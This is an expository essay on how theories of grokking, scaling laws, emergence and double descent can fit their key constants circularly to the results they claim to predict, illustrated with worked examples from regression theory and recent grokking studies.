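# Circular parameter fitting in explanations of grokking, scaling laws, emergence and double descent

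## What makes a fit circular

A fit is circular when somebody estimates a number that a theory relies on from the same result that the theory claims to predict. The number is the theory's key quantity, and the result is its outcome. The theories try to explain regularities in neural networks that nobody derived in advance. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training changes in small steps until the program does well on a set of examples. Many of the theories rely on a single key quantity, such as a critical size for the weights or the dimension of the data.

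Suppose a network masters its training examples and then needs another 5,000 steps before it does well on examples it has never seen. Someone proposes the formula

delay = c / (η × λ)

where η is the learning rate (roughly, how far each training step moves the parameters), λ is the weight decay (which sets how much training shrinks every parameter at each step) and c is a constant that nobody knows beforehand. In this run η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so c has to be 5. Put 5 back into the formula and out comes a delay of 5,000 steps, exactly right. But a delay of 50 steps would have given c = 0.05 and the same perfect agreement, and so would a delay of five million. The match would hold even if weight decay had nothing to do with the delay.

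If we now halve the weight decay, keep c at 5 and train again, the formula gives 10,000 steps. We would learn something about the formula whether the network took 14,000 steps, which would make the prediction 29% too low, or 10,100.

Setting a constant on one experiment and holding it fixed for others is calibration, and Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried it on real delays in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. They set the two constants of a somewhat richer formula on a single combination of settings, then predicted the delay in 26 other runs. The average error was 17.7%, over delays that differed by a factor of 41. This is about as accurate as one could hope for, since repeated runs with identical settings vary by roughly 20%. However, one constant, a correction to the speed at which the weights shrink, differed between architectures. It was 0.24 for a one-layer transformer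 (the network design behind today's language models) and 0.37 for a two-layer variant. The predicted delay varies inversely with this constant, so using 0.24 for the two-layer network would by itself make the prediction about 50% too long.

### Four phenomena

Grokking is good test performance that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers first documented it in 2022 on small tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 makes 2. The network memorises the sums in its training set, keeps getting the others wrong for thousands of steps, and then gets nearly all of them right. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the open question as "Why does grokking take so long?" Most of the theories try to predict the length of this delay.

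A scaling law is a power-law relation between a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) and its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. In the simplest form, L = A × N^(−α), where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and A a constant. The exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as models get bigger. Making a model ten times larger lowers its loss by about 21% if α = 0.1 and by about half if α = 0.3. It is easy to read α off a plot of measured losses but hard to explain why it has that value.

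An ability is called emergent when the score on a task stays near chance in smaller models and rises sharply in larger ones. Accuracy on a four-option test, for example, might stay at 25% while model size grows a hundredfold, then rise sharply, even though the loss may fall smoothly the whole time. Some explanations attribute the sharp rise to how the test turns answers into scores, and others to the loss reaching a level at which the ability appears.

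In double descent, a model's test error (its error on examples outside the training set) falls as the model gains parameters, climbs to a peak, and then falls again. The textbook curve is U-shaped, with test error falling and then climbing as the model starts to fit noise. The peak in double descent tends to be near the interpolation threshold, where the model first becomes able to fit its training data exactly. In plain linear regression, this happens when there are as many parameters as training examples. A similar curve can appear over training time instead of model size.

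### Where the value can come from

The key quantity in an explanation of any of these phenomena can come from five sources. The weakest is the outcome itself, as with c = 5 above. A less obvious example is a "critical" weight norm (the overall size of the parameters, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares) that a researcher reads off when a network starts to generalise. Saying afterwards that this network generalised when it reached its critical norm adds no information, but finding the same norm in many different runs does, because the values could have differed. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a spread of only 1–2% in this norm across a twofold range of training-set fractions.

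Next is calibration, where the value is still fitted to the same kind of outcome, but in a different experiment, so the theory can fail. A success is stronger evidence the more the experiments differ. A calibrated constant can also absorb whatever the theory has left out, and it is fair to describe that 0.24 this way.

A researcher can instead measure the trained network without looking at the outcome. The delay law in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* uses the ratio between the squared weight norm when memorisation is complete and the squared norm after grokking. This ratio doesn't include the delay, but nobody can measure the second norm until the network has grokked, so the law in this form explains a delay only after the fact. Truong and colleagues also designed a procedure for use at the moment of memorisation, which missed by 34.6% on average. A measurement can also depend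 on the outcome indirectly. The 0.24 in the first-passage formula comes from the slope at which the weights shrink, but Truong and colleagues fit that slope over a window that closes just before the network groks, so the delay determines which data go into the fit.

Measurements on the raw data or on the untrained network avoid this circularity. If someone computes the dimension of a set of images before training a network on them, training cannot affect the result. But there are often several respectable ways to measure such a quantity, and a researcher who picks the one that agrees with the outcome makes the fit circular again.

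The strongest source for a parameter's value is derivation or experimental design. In theory, under plain gradient descent with weight decay, the squared weight norm shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step once the training data pull only weakly on the weights, so the rate does not need to be fitted. The theorem does not cover AdamW, the optimiser that most grokking experiments use, and the measured rate there is about a quarter of the derived one. A derived value has the merit that it can be clearly wrong, as this one is for AdamW. In experimental design, the researcher sets the key quantity directly. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes networks whose norm the experimenters held at a chosen multiple ρ of the critical value throughout training. The networks grokked at every norm, with a delay that grew as e^(αρ), where α is a constant unrelated to the scaling exponent.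 Because the experimenters chose ρ, its value does not depend on the delay. However, α was fitted to the delays, so the close fit (R² above 0.99) is evidence for the exponential shape but does not predict any particular delay.

This order is only approximate, since a constant calibrated on small networks that then works on much larger ones may deserve more trust than an unreliable measurement of the data. But deep learning researchers have less excuse than most scientists for staying at the weak end of the order. As *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, the ingredients of deep learning are explicit and measurable, and "nothing about the learning process is hidden".

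### Why fitting is not the fault

The philosopher Colin Howson used an urn example to argue against the view that a theory never gains support from facts its author built it to fit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. In an example like his, an urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a thousand tickets, putting each one back, gets 620 black, and proposes that about 62% of the tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it comes straight from them.

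With the urn, we already have good reason to believe the background model (independent draws, each with the same chance of black), and only the proportion is in question. With the delay, the background model is itself in doubt. We can use one run to calculate c if the formula is right, but not to test whether the formula is right.

More data can distinguish between rival formulas once there are more measurements than constants. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, work through a case with two formulas, z = ax + by + c and z = dx + ey² + f. Suppose z is 6 at x = 1, y = 2; 8 at x = 2, y = 3; and 12 at x = 2, y = 4. Both formulas can match all three measurements exactly, the first as z = −2x + 4y and the second as z = −(6/7)x + (4/7)y² + 32/7. At x = 3, y = 4, the first predicts 10 and the second about 11.1. A fourth measurement there gives 10, which matches the first formula.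 The first three measurements were used to fix the three constants in each formula, so only the fourth could distinguish between them. Real data are noisy, so the division between fitting and testing is seldom this clean, but the same counting applies.

Machine learning models can also produce empty matches. In lecture slides on validity, Riezler and Hagmann give the example of the liver part of a clinical score for organ failure, which doctors assign by applying fixed cut-offs to the level of bilirubin in the blood. A model that receives bilirubin as an input will reproduce the score almost perfectly, but it will have learned only the cut-offs and will be of no use for patients without a bilirubin reading. Neuroscientists call a related fault circular analysis.

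### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone adjusted the theory to fit it. William Whewell thought it does, because a theory could hardly predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar".

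The date of a fact's discovery probably doesn't matter. John Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that a fact's support for a theory depends on whether the theory needed the fact to fix a free parameter, not on which came first. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but you can compute it by shining the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands. Those bands support the theory with that wavelength filled in only if you already have grounds for believing the wave theory. If you then use the same wavelength to predict the pattern behind a single slit, a success supports the wave theory itself. This explains why calibration works. It also means that a theory can "predict" a fact that was already known. Astronomers had long known that planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. This followed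 from Copernicus's moving Earth without any adjustment, while Ptolemy's system had to add extra circles and tune them. A scaling exponent published years ago can therefore still support a theory that derives it without using it to set a parameter.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the danger in accommodation is overfitting. Data contain noise, and a theorist who shapes a theory around the data may fit the noise along with the signal. A successful prediction is evidence that this did not happen. But they suggest that accommodation is no longer suspect if we can guard against overfitting directly. One guard is the Akaike score, which is the log-probability of the data under the best-fitting version of a model minus the number of adjustable parameters. Another is cross-validation, which fits the model to all the data points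 except one, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for each point. Both guards evaluate only the chosen formula and don't account for how many others its author tried and discarded.

*Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014) argues that data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they pass a severity test, meaning that so good a fit would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. Ordinary measurement passes this test. A reliable scale always yields some weight that fits its own reading, but it would be unlikely to read three ounces if the object did not weigh about three ounces. Hitchcock and Sober had objected that Mayo's criterion rules out the scale, since the procedure produces a fitting hypothesis whatever the object weighs. Mayo replies that they confuse a fit that is guaranteed whatever the data are with one that is guaranteed whether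 or not the hypothesis is true, and that only the second kind is a problem. The reply seems right, and it clarifies what is wrong with the delay formula. Solving for c guarantees a match whatever the delay turns out to be. This does not undermine the modest claim "c is 5, if the formula holds", but it does mean that the match cannot support the formula, because the match would be just as certain if the formula were false. Mayo's criterion also counts against a formula chosen after others were tried and discarded, because a search through 20 unrelated factors is more likely than not to turn up at least one that looks statistically significant by chance.

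The boldest defence of using data twice comes from climate science. Aerosols, small particles in the air, cool the planet, but physics alone gives only a rough estimate of how much, so modellers tune the amount until their simulations match the temperature record. Some climate scientists refuse to count this match as evidence for the model because they consider that circular. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, think this goes too far. In Bayesian reasoning, which updates the probability of hypotheses as evidence comes in, a model with free parameters is a family of specific models. Evidence supports the family according to how well its members fit on average, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. The same record can therefore identify the best aerosol value and also favour one family over another. They cite a comparison of models that include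 both natural and human influences on climate with models that include human influences alone. All the best-performing versions included both influences, and the same temperatures narrowed the range of values for the aerosol effect.

This helps circular fits less than it may seem to. Averaging over all values of a formula's constants penalises a formula that could have matched anything, because most of those values fit badly. If two formulas can each match every possible result equally well, the data favour neither. A one-constant formula fitted to one delay is in this position, and Worrall, Mayo and the Bayesians all agree that the fit gives it no support. They disagree about theories with a few fitted constants and rather more data. For those theories, the useful thing to know is how badly they could have failed.

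Not everyone agrees that prediction supports a theory better than accommodation does. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation has an advantage because someone who adjusts a theory to fit the data has less reason to manipulate the data to fit the theory. This advantage should matter less when code and training runs are public, because others can repeat the experiment.

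### Four questions

The key quantity in an explanation should be something a second researcher could measure without asking the first. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) mocks theories that exist only to explain a single puzzle by inventing one that explains double descent and grokking through "prime network parameters". A key quantity with no role outside the curve it explains is open to much the same criticism.

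The value of a constant comes from one of the five sources. A theory may draw on several of them, even within one formula, so the source of each constant needs to be identified separately.

An out-of-sample test uses results that played no part in choosing the theory's constants or its form. A new architecture or task is a harder test than new random seeds at the same settings. In the first-passage study, the average error rose from 17.7% to 23.3% when Truong and colleagues widened the comparison to 46 runs that included other tasks.

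Their formula multiplies 1/(ηλ) by the logarithm of the ratio by which the squared weight norm has to fall. They found that this ratio stays fairly stable within one architecture, so the logarithm barely changes from run to run and the formula is close to c/(ηλ), where c is a single constant. An error of 17.7% is good evidence that delays depend on the learning rate and the weight decay in roughly this way. To judge whether the weight norm improves the predictions, one would need to know how much worse c/(ηλ) does on the same 26 runs.

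## Double descent: complexity measures and closed-form error curves

In linear regression, mathematicians can calculate a double descent curve without fitting anything to it. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of p inputs and learns the p weights from n training examples. In the simplest case, the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the true answer is a weighted sum of those inputs plus random noise.

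With fewer parameters than examples, least squares gives the single set of weights that fits the training data best. With more parameters, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the model uses the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero.

The test error depends on the ratio g = p/n, the noise variance s and the signal strength r, which is the sum of the squared true weights. When p and n are both large, the excess error (the squared error on top of the noise that no model could predict) is

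s × g/(1 − g) when g is below 1, and

r × (1 − 1/g) + s/(g − 1) when g is above 1.

Here is what the formula gives for 200 examples if s = 1 and r = 5:

| Parameters | g | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 190 | 0.95 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 210 | 1.05 | 0.24 | 20 | 20.24 |
| 400 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 5. The regression's excess error is about four times as large at 190 and 210 parameters, but falls below 5 again at 400.

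The peak comes from the noise column. Near g = 1 the model has barely enough parameters to fit every training label, noise included, and fitting them often requires very large weights, which distort its predictions on new examples. With 400 parameters it can fit the same labels using more, smaller weights. But 200 examples give information about the true weights in only 200 of the 400 possible directions, so half of the signal is lost (2.5 out of 5). As more parameters are added, the growing loss of signal eventually outweighs the drop in noise error, so the excess error falls to about 3.47 near 362 parameters and then rises slowly towards 5.

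The location of the peak can't be adjusted to fit the data, because the theory puts it at p = n whatever s and r are. If simulations had put it at p = n/2 or p = 2n, the theory would have been wrong. The height of the peak depends on s and r, which experimenters choose in a simulation but would have to estimate on real data. The formula is exact only in the limit of large p and n. For normally distributed inputs and 200 examples, the exact average at 190 parameters is 190/9, or about 21.1, while the formula gives 19. At 100 parameters the difference is only 1%.

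This simple case has no first descent because the error only rises below the threshold. To get the full curve, Hastie and colleagues let the true answer depend on some inputs that the model never sees. Adding parameters then lowers the error at first, and the lowest error can come after the peak. They also showed that with correlated inputs, the error depends on how the true weights line up with the directions in which the inputs vary most. If they line up well, the error can keep falling as the model grows.

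The theory also covers ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. With the best choice of penalty, the peak goes away and the penalised model beats the unpenalised one at every size. When some relevant inputs are missing, the best size for the penalised model is around g = 1, where the unpenalised model does worst. A theory shaped only to reproduce a peak would have been unlikely to predict this correctly.

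Hastie and colleagues state that this analysis applies to neural networks only when training barely moves the parameters from their starting values, which researchers call lazy training. The network then behaves like a linear model. Most useful networks learn new features, and the formula doesn't describe that.

### Error curves computed from measured data

Kernel regression lies between linear regression and a deep network. A kernel is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression uses it to weight each training label in a new prediction. This is equivalent to linear regression on a huge set of features that the kernel computes from each input, so the least-squares theory applies if we know how those features vary. The theory also applies to random-feature models, which are networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Hastie and colleagues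 solved one random-feature case, and Mei and Montanari (2019) then completed the calculation.

Several groups, including Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), arrived at what is essentially the same formula for the test error of ridge regression on arbitrary features. In the version that Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, give, it reads

test error ≈ (dκ/dδ) × κ² × Σ eᵢbᵢ² / (κ + eᵢ)²

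where δ is the penalty on large weights, eᵢ is the variance of the features along direction i, and bᵢ is the weight that the true function puts on that direction. The quantity κ works as a cut-off, and it follows from δ, the number of examples and the variances. If eᵢ is far above κ, the model learns direction i and the term nearly vanishes. If eᵢ is far below κ, the term is close to eᵢbᵢ², which means that the model misses that part of the signal entirely. More data lowers κ, so the model learns more directions. The factor in front, dκ/dδ, becomes very large near the interpolation threshold when the penalty is small, and this is where the peak comes from.

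The formula has no constant to fit, but it requires knowing the true function and the variances of the full data distribution, so Wei and colleagues call it the "omniscient" estimate. For real images, those inputs have to be estimated.

In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) studied the task of telling odd from even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. They used the full data set to estimate how the features vary, got the theory's other inputs from the labels, and computed the test error for each training-set size. They did this for the raw pixels, for random features, for the kernel that random features approach as their number grows, and for a fixed set of image filters. The computed curves followed the errors they measured over ten runs. This could easily have failed, because the theory assumes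 that the features are normally distributed, and those of handwritten digits are not. Loureiro and colleagues also show cases where the computed and measured curves differ. Some of their other examples use features from networks they had already trained, so the theory's inputs there come partly from an earlier training run.

The calculation uses the data set's labels, so this is better seen as a test of the formula than as a forecast for unlabelled data. The test is still fair, because the calculation uses no measured test error and one set of measurements has to produce the right error at every training-set size.

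Wei and colleagues needed less. They used generalised cross-validation, a formula from the 1970s that estimates test error from the training data alone:

estimated test error = training error / (average of δ/(δ + êᵢ))²

where the êᵢ are the variances measured on the training set. The denominator shrinks as the model gains freedom to chase individual labels. If the average is 0.5 and the training error is 0.02, the estimate is 0.02/0.25, or 0.08.

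They tried this on kernels extracted from ResNets, a common family of image-recognition networks, with 18 to 101 layers. Some of the networks had random parameters and others had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The estimates were accurate over a wide range of training-set sizes and penalties, including settings where the training error alone was a poor guide to the test error. Other theories did badly on the same kernels. Many bound the test error by a quantity proportional to the norm of the learned weights divided by √n. On a random ResNet-18, this quantity went up as the data set grew, while the test error went down.

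This success has two limits. First, kernel regression on a pretrained network isn't the same as training that network further. On CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), the kernel version of a ResNet-34 misclassified 19.0% of test images, compared with 15.9% for the network after further training. Second, generalised cross-validation estimates the error of an already fitted model, so it does not by itself predict the error with ten times more data.

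Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, went back to the raw images. Earlier methods had to build the kernel's full table of similarities and analyse it numerically. Karkada and colleagues replaced this step with an approximation that they call the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. It says that the functions a kernel learns separately are polynomials in the principal components of the images (the directions in which pixel values vary most), and that each has a priority of

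cₖ × (the product of the variances of the components in it)

where k is the degree of the polynomial and cₖ comes from the kernel's formula. Suppose the two leading components have variances of 0.5 and 0.2. The square of the leading component then has priority 0.25c₂, while the product of the two components has 0.1c₂, so the kernel needs more examples to learn the product.

For artificial targets, the covariance of the images was enough to predict the whole curve. For real classification tasks, Karkada and colleagues also needed the true labels to measure how much of the target each polynomial accounts for. They made this measurement once, without reference to any kernel, and used it to predict curves for different kernels. Because it was not refitted for each kernel, it could not easily compensate for errors in the theory. The predictions worked on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers)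 and ImageNet. They gave the number of examples needed to learn a polynomial, whereas much of the earlier theory gave only the rate at which that number grows.

They also looked for conditions that break the approximation, and found that it fails when the kernel is too narrow and, for some kernels, when the data vary in too few directions. It also gets less accurate as data sets get simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, because simpler data look less like a normal distribution. Theories rarely do better on harder data, so this is welcome, but it would be risky to count on it outside images.

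As a step towards networks that learn their own features, they trained a separate three-layer network on each polynomial and recorded how long it took to reach a fixed error. The networks learned the polynomials in roughly the predicted order, and the time was inversely proportional to the square root of the priority. The order is a real prediction from the raw data, but it does not yet give the final test error of such a network.

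### Effective model complexity

Nobody has a formula for the interpolation threshold of a deep network trained in the usual way. The number of parameters is a poor guide, since two networks of equal size may differ greatly in how much data they can fit. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring the threshold using the effective model complexity of a training procedure, which is the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches an average training error of at most ε. The procedure includes the optimiser and the length of training, so training the same network for longer increases its effective complexity.

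They hypothesize that if the effective complexity is "sufficiently smaller" or "sufficiently larger" than n, the number of training examples, any change that raises it will lower the test error. When it is close to n, in what they call the critical regime, such a change might lower or raise the test error.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose ε and use 0.1 as a rule of thumb. They also say they have no formal meaning for "sufficiently" and don't fully understand what determines the width of the critical interval. The choice of ε matters because many of their experiments add label noise, which means deliberately giving some training images a wrong label. Fitting these wrong labels is supposed to cause the peak, but with ε at 0.1 a network can count as fitting the data before it has begun to fit them. If 5% of the labels are wrong, for example, a network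 that recognises every image correctly has a training error of 5%, which is already below the threshold.

Even so, the measurement isn't strictly circular, because the key quantity comes from training error and the outcome is a peak in test error. A network that has just managed to fit its training set need not have high test error, so the hypothesis could have failed. Nakkiran and colleagues tested it in several ways. Adding label noise, training on altered copies of the images (data augmentation) and using more examples all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger models. The hypothesis also implies that a large enough network can pass through a peak during a single training run, which happened when some labels were wrong. Finally, it allows for cases where more data makes test performance worse. For some sizes of translation model, training on 18,000 samples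 gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000, because the larger set had pushed those models into the critical regime.

A derivation would still be much better. You have to train a network, probably many times, to find out how many examples it can fit, and by then you could have measured the test error directly. The method also doesn't explain why the network can fit 20,000 examples and not 40,000. It predicts where a peak would be, but not how high it would be or whether there will be one. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 (the same kind of small photographs, in ten classes), the test error showed only a plateau near the threshold when all the labels were correct.

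OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of this work, says that the peak occurs "predictably" where models can barely fit the training set. That word is fair for the peak's location but would be too generous for the shape of the whole curve, because the width of the critical interval isn't fixed. Wherever test error rises with complexity, a defender of the hypothesis can say that the interval must extend that far. The fit is then circular, because the interval was chosen to match the outcome. Fixing the width beforehand, for instance at complexities between n/2 and 2n, would prevent this.

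The measured peak in test error matches the derived one in one case, a model with d random Fourier features (random waves computed from the input). The effective complexity of this model is d. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied both d and the number of training examples, n, on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the peak followed the line n = d.

The threshold also helps explain why many practitioners never see double descent. If training stops before the network has fitted its data, the network never reaches the critical regime. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* suggests this may be why the peak generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models scale. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found at least one exception, a peak for ResNets on CIFAR-100 that appeared even when they stopped each run at the best possible moment.

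### Other ways to count parameters

Some researchers think double descent is puzzling because of what is plotted on the horizontal axis. If the number of parameters is a bad measure of complexity, plotting error against a better measure might produce a familiar curve.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, count only the parameters that the data have determined. They measure how sharply the training loss curves upwards in different directions from the trained parameters. Each direction with curvature h adds h/(h + z) to the count, where z is a constant the researcher chooses. With curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.1 and z = 1, the count is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.09, so the three parameters count as about two.

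Computing this effective dimensionality requires a trained network but no test inputs or test labels. Maddox and colleagues computed it for ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-100. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, both the effective dimensionality and the test loss fell as width increased. In narrower networks, effective dimensionality did not track the test loss, so it accounts for the second descent but not the whole curve. No formula converts it into a test loss, so the evidence is that two curves have similar shapes, which is much weaker than the numerical agreement in the kernel studies.

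Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, point out that in linear regression this count doesn't decrease once p exceeds n, and so cannot explain the second descent. Maddox and colleagues, however, show a linear example in which it does decrease, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) repeats the explanation for both a ResNet-18 and a linear model. The algebra seems to support Curth and colleagues. Adding an input to a linear model can only increase the nonzero curvatures of the squared error or leave them unchanged, and each term h/(h + z) grows with h. The count could fall only if something else changed with the size of the model, such as the scale of the inputs or the value of z.

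Curth and colleagues offer their own explanation of double descent in decision trees, boosting (which adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors so far) and linear regression. They re-examined the experiments that had made double descent famous and found that the horizontal axis in each combined two ways of adding parameters. For trees, the original experimenters first let a single tree grow more leaves. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so once it reached that limit, they added parameters by averaging more trees. Test error followed an ordinary U or L shape along each axis separately. The second descent began where the experimenters switched from one to the other, and by switching earlier, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it.

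Linear regression has a similar switch, though it is harder to see. Curth and colleagues prove that when p > n, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to compressing the p inputs into n combinations without using the labels, then fitting those combinations by ordinary least squares. Up to p = n, each new input adds a weight to fit. Beyond that, the number of fitted weights stays at n, and new inputs only improve the combinations. By controlling the number of fitted weights and the quality of the combinations separately, they produced error peaks away from p = n, and even several peaks in one curve.

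This doesn't contradict the formula of Hastie and colleagues, which assumes that the model uses every input it has, so the switch has to come at p = n. But it shows that a peak at the interpolation threshold results from how the experimenter makes the model bigger. Plotting test error against a different axis doesn't change the errors themselves. In the example above, widening the model from 100 to 190 parameters still raises the error from 1 to 19.

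Curth and colleagues put both mechanisms on one scale by defining an effective number of parameters for any method whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. For each new input, they sum the squared weights. They then average these sums over the inputs and multiply by n, the number of training examples. If a method averages the labels of the 5 nearest neighbours among 10,000 training examples, each weight is 1/5, the squares add up to 1/5, and the effective number is 2,000. When they plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

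The count uses no test labels, but it does need the test inputs. Measured on the training inputs, the count for linear regression stays at n for every model beyond the threshold, because the model's prediction for each training example is that example's own label.

The count is not fitted to the test error, but the two are closely related. In linear regression, the noise variance times the sum of squared weights is exactly the part of the test error that comes from noise. For the table above, the count is therefore 200 times the noise column, which gives 200, 3,800, 4,000 and 200. Where noise dominates, a plot of test error against this count is largely a plot of the error against one of its own components, so we should expect the peak to disappear. The count alone also doesn't determine the error. The models with 100 and 400 parameters both have an effective number of 200, but their excess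 errors are 1 and 3.5 because only the larger model loses part of the signal. Curth and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since they draw a separate U-shaped curve for each setting of the other axis.

They deliberately left out deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the effective-parameter count to neural networks on CIFAR-10, again with different values for training and test inputs. It finds that bigger networks do not necessarily use more effective parameters on unseen images.

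### Measurements inside the network

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measure the features that a network has learned. They split the network into an encoder, which turns an input into a list of features, and a readout, the final layer, which turns those features into an answer. They suggest that both grokking and the training-time form of double descent occur when the encoder and readout learn at different speeds.

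All the measurements are taken at the last layer before the answer, at intervals throughout training. One is the smallest number of dimensions that keeps the classes apart, where a low number indicates good features. Another is the accuracy of a fresh linear readout, or probe, trained on the same features. If the probe does much better than the network, the features are fine and the network's own readout is at fault. A third is how well the geometry of the features matches the labels, which affects how quickly the readout can learn.

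In Chou and colleagues' double descent example, some of the training labels are wrong. While test accuracy falls, the probe stops improving, the classes become harder to separate, and the features match the labels less well. When test accuracy recovers, the features match the wrong training labels better than they match the correct ones. The probe, which they score on the correct labels, is more accurate than the network on both training and test images.

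This is useful for diagnosis, but it describes the run as it happens. The measurements use test images and their labels, and Chou and colleagues divide the run into stages by whether test accuracy is falling or rising. An independent version would have to identify the stages from the features alone and then predict when test accuracy will change direction. Chou and colleagues don't fit a constant to the curve, so their account isn't circular in the way that solving for c was, but it also doesn't predict the time or size of the peak.

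Its best evidence is that the peak and the warning signs both disappeared when Chou and colleagues removed the wrong labels. They conclude that the peak came from an unusual way of training. The result agrees with earlier experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, who list no training-time peak in any run with clean labels. But Nakkiran's group also found peaks over model size with clean labels, both on CIFAR-100 and in translation, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation of double descent.

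## Grokking delay explained by the size of the weights

Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark proposed in *Omnigrok* (2022) that a network generalises when its weight norm lies in a certain range. A network that has just memorised its training examples tends to have weights that are too large. Weight decay then shrinks them until the norm enters that range, and the grokking delay is the time this takes. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* summarises the theory as saying that the delay should be inversely proportional to the weight decay, and that starting with smaller weights is another way to reach the range.

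A formula follows in a few steps. Let V be the squared weight norm, and suppose the training data no longer pull on the weights. Each step then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, so V shrinks by a fraction of about r = 2ηλ. After t steps it has fallen from V_mem, its value at memorisation, to V_mem × e^(−rt). If the network generalises when V reaches some value V_target, we can solve for t:

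delay = ln(V_mem / V_target) / r

If V has to fall from 12,000 to 2,400, for instance, the logarithm is ln 5, or 1.61. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, r is 0.002 and the delay is 805 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, but doubling V_mem adds only 347 steps, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the norms.

### How the formula becomes circular

The formula simply returns the observed delay if r and V_target are both measured using the moment of grokking. The obvious ways to measure them do this, taking r from the slope of ln V against time between memorisation and grokking, and V_target from the value of V when the network groks. If V took 3,000 steps to fall from 12,000 to 2,400, the average slope is 1.61/3,000, and the formula gives 1.61 ÷ (1.61/3,000) = 3,000 steps. The norms cancel, so the formula would "predict" any other moment just as accurately if both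 measurements used that moment instead of grokking.

Truong and colleagues include a similar calculation in their first-passage paper of May 2026. For 29 runs of a two-layer transformer, they fitted r separately to each run's shrinking phase and got an average error of 5.1%. They acknowledge that the formula then "essentially reverses the fit". When they took both constants from 20 of the runs and predicted the other nine, the error was 15.5%.

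Even for the second test, Truong and colleagues had to change the outcome. Elsewhere in the paper, they count a network as having grokked when it reaches 99% accuracy on unseen examples, but here they used 95%. They lowered the target because, although all 29 runs reached 95% within 4,240 steps, the nine held-out runs then fluctuated and took between 5,700 and 46,880 steps to reach 99%. The change was sensible, since the norm had fallen too far and was growing back, which the formula doesn't cover, but they found this reason by looking at the runs.

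### A law that needs the norm after grokking

The first version of the law, which Truong and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the norm after grokking as V_target and takes r from a curve fitted to the norm between memorisation and grokking. Both inputs therefore depend on the outcome, although, unlike in the example above, they don't cancel exactly.

The main evidence for the role of the norms is a correlation of 0.91 between the measured delay and the delay from the formula. It was measured over 49 runs on modular addition, with seven moduli from 53 to 127 and the same learning rate and weight decay throughout. The law requires more than a high correlation. Under it, the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the norm ratio, so the delay divided by that logarithm should be the same at every modulus. At modulus 53 the logarithm was 3.35 and the delay 2,086 steps, which is 622 steps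 per unit. At modulus 127 the logarithm was 2.01 and the delay 585 steps, which is 290 steps per unit.

These networks trained on half of all possible sums, so the training set also grew almost sixfold between the smallest modulus and the largest. Any other quantity that rises or falls steadily with the modulus would also have correlated with the delay.

The predicted delays in the March paper also correspond to a shrinkage rate of 0.0020 per step at every modulus, although the paper reports a fitted rate of 0.00145 for these runs. The correlation is the same with either rate, but with the fitted rate every predicted delay would be too long, by 11% at modulus 53 and by 137% at modulus 127.

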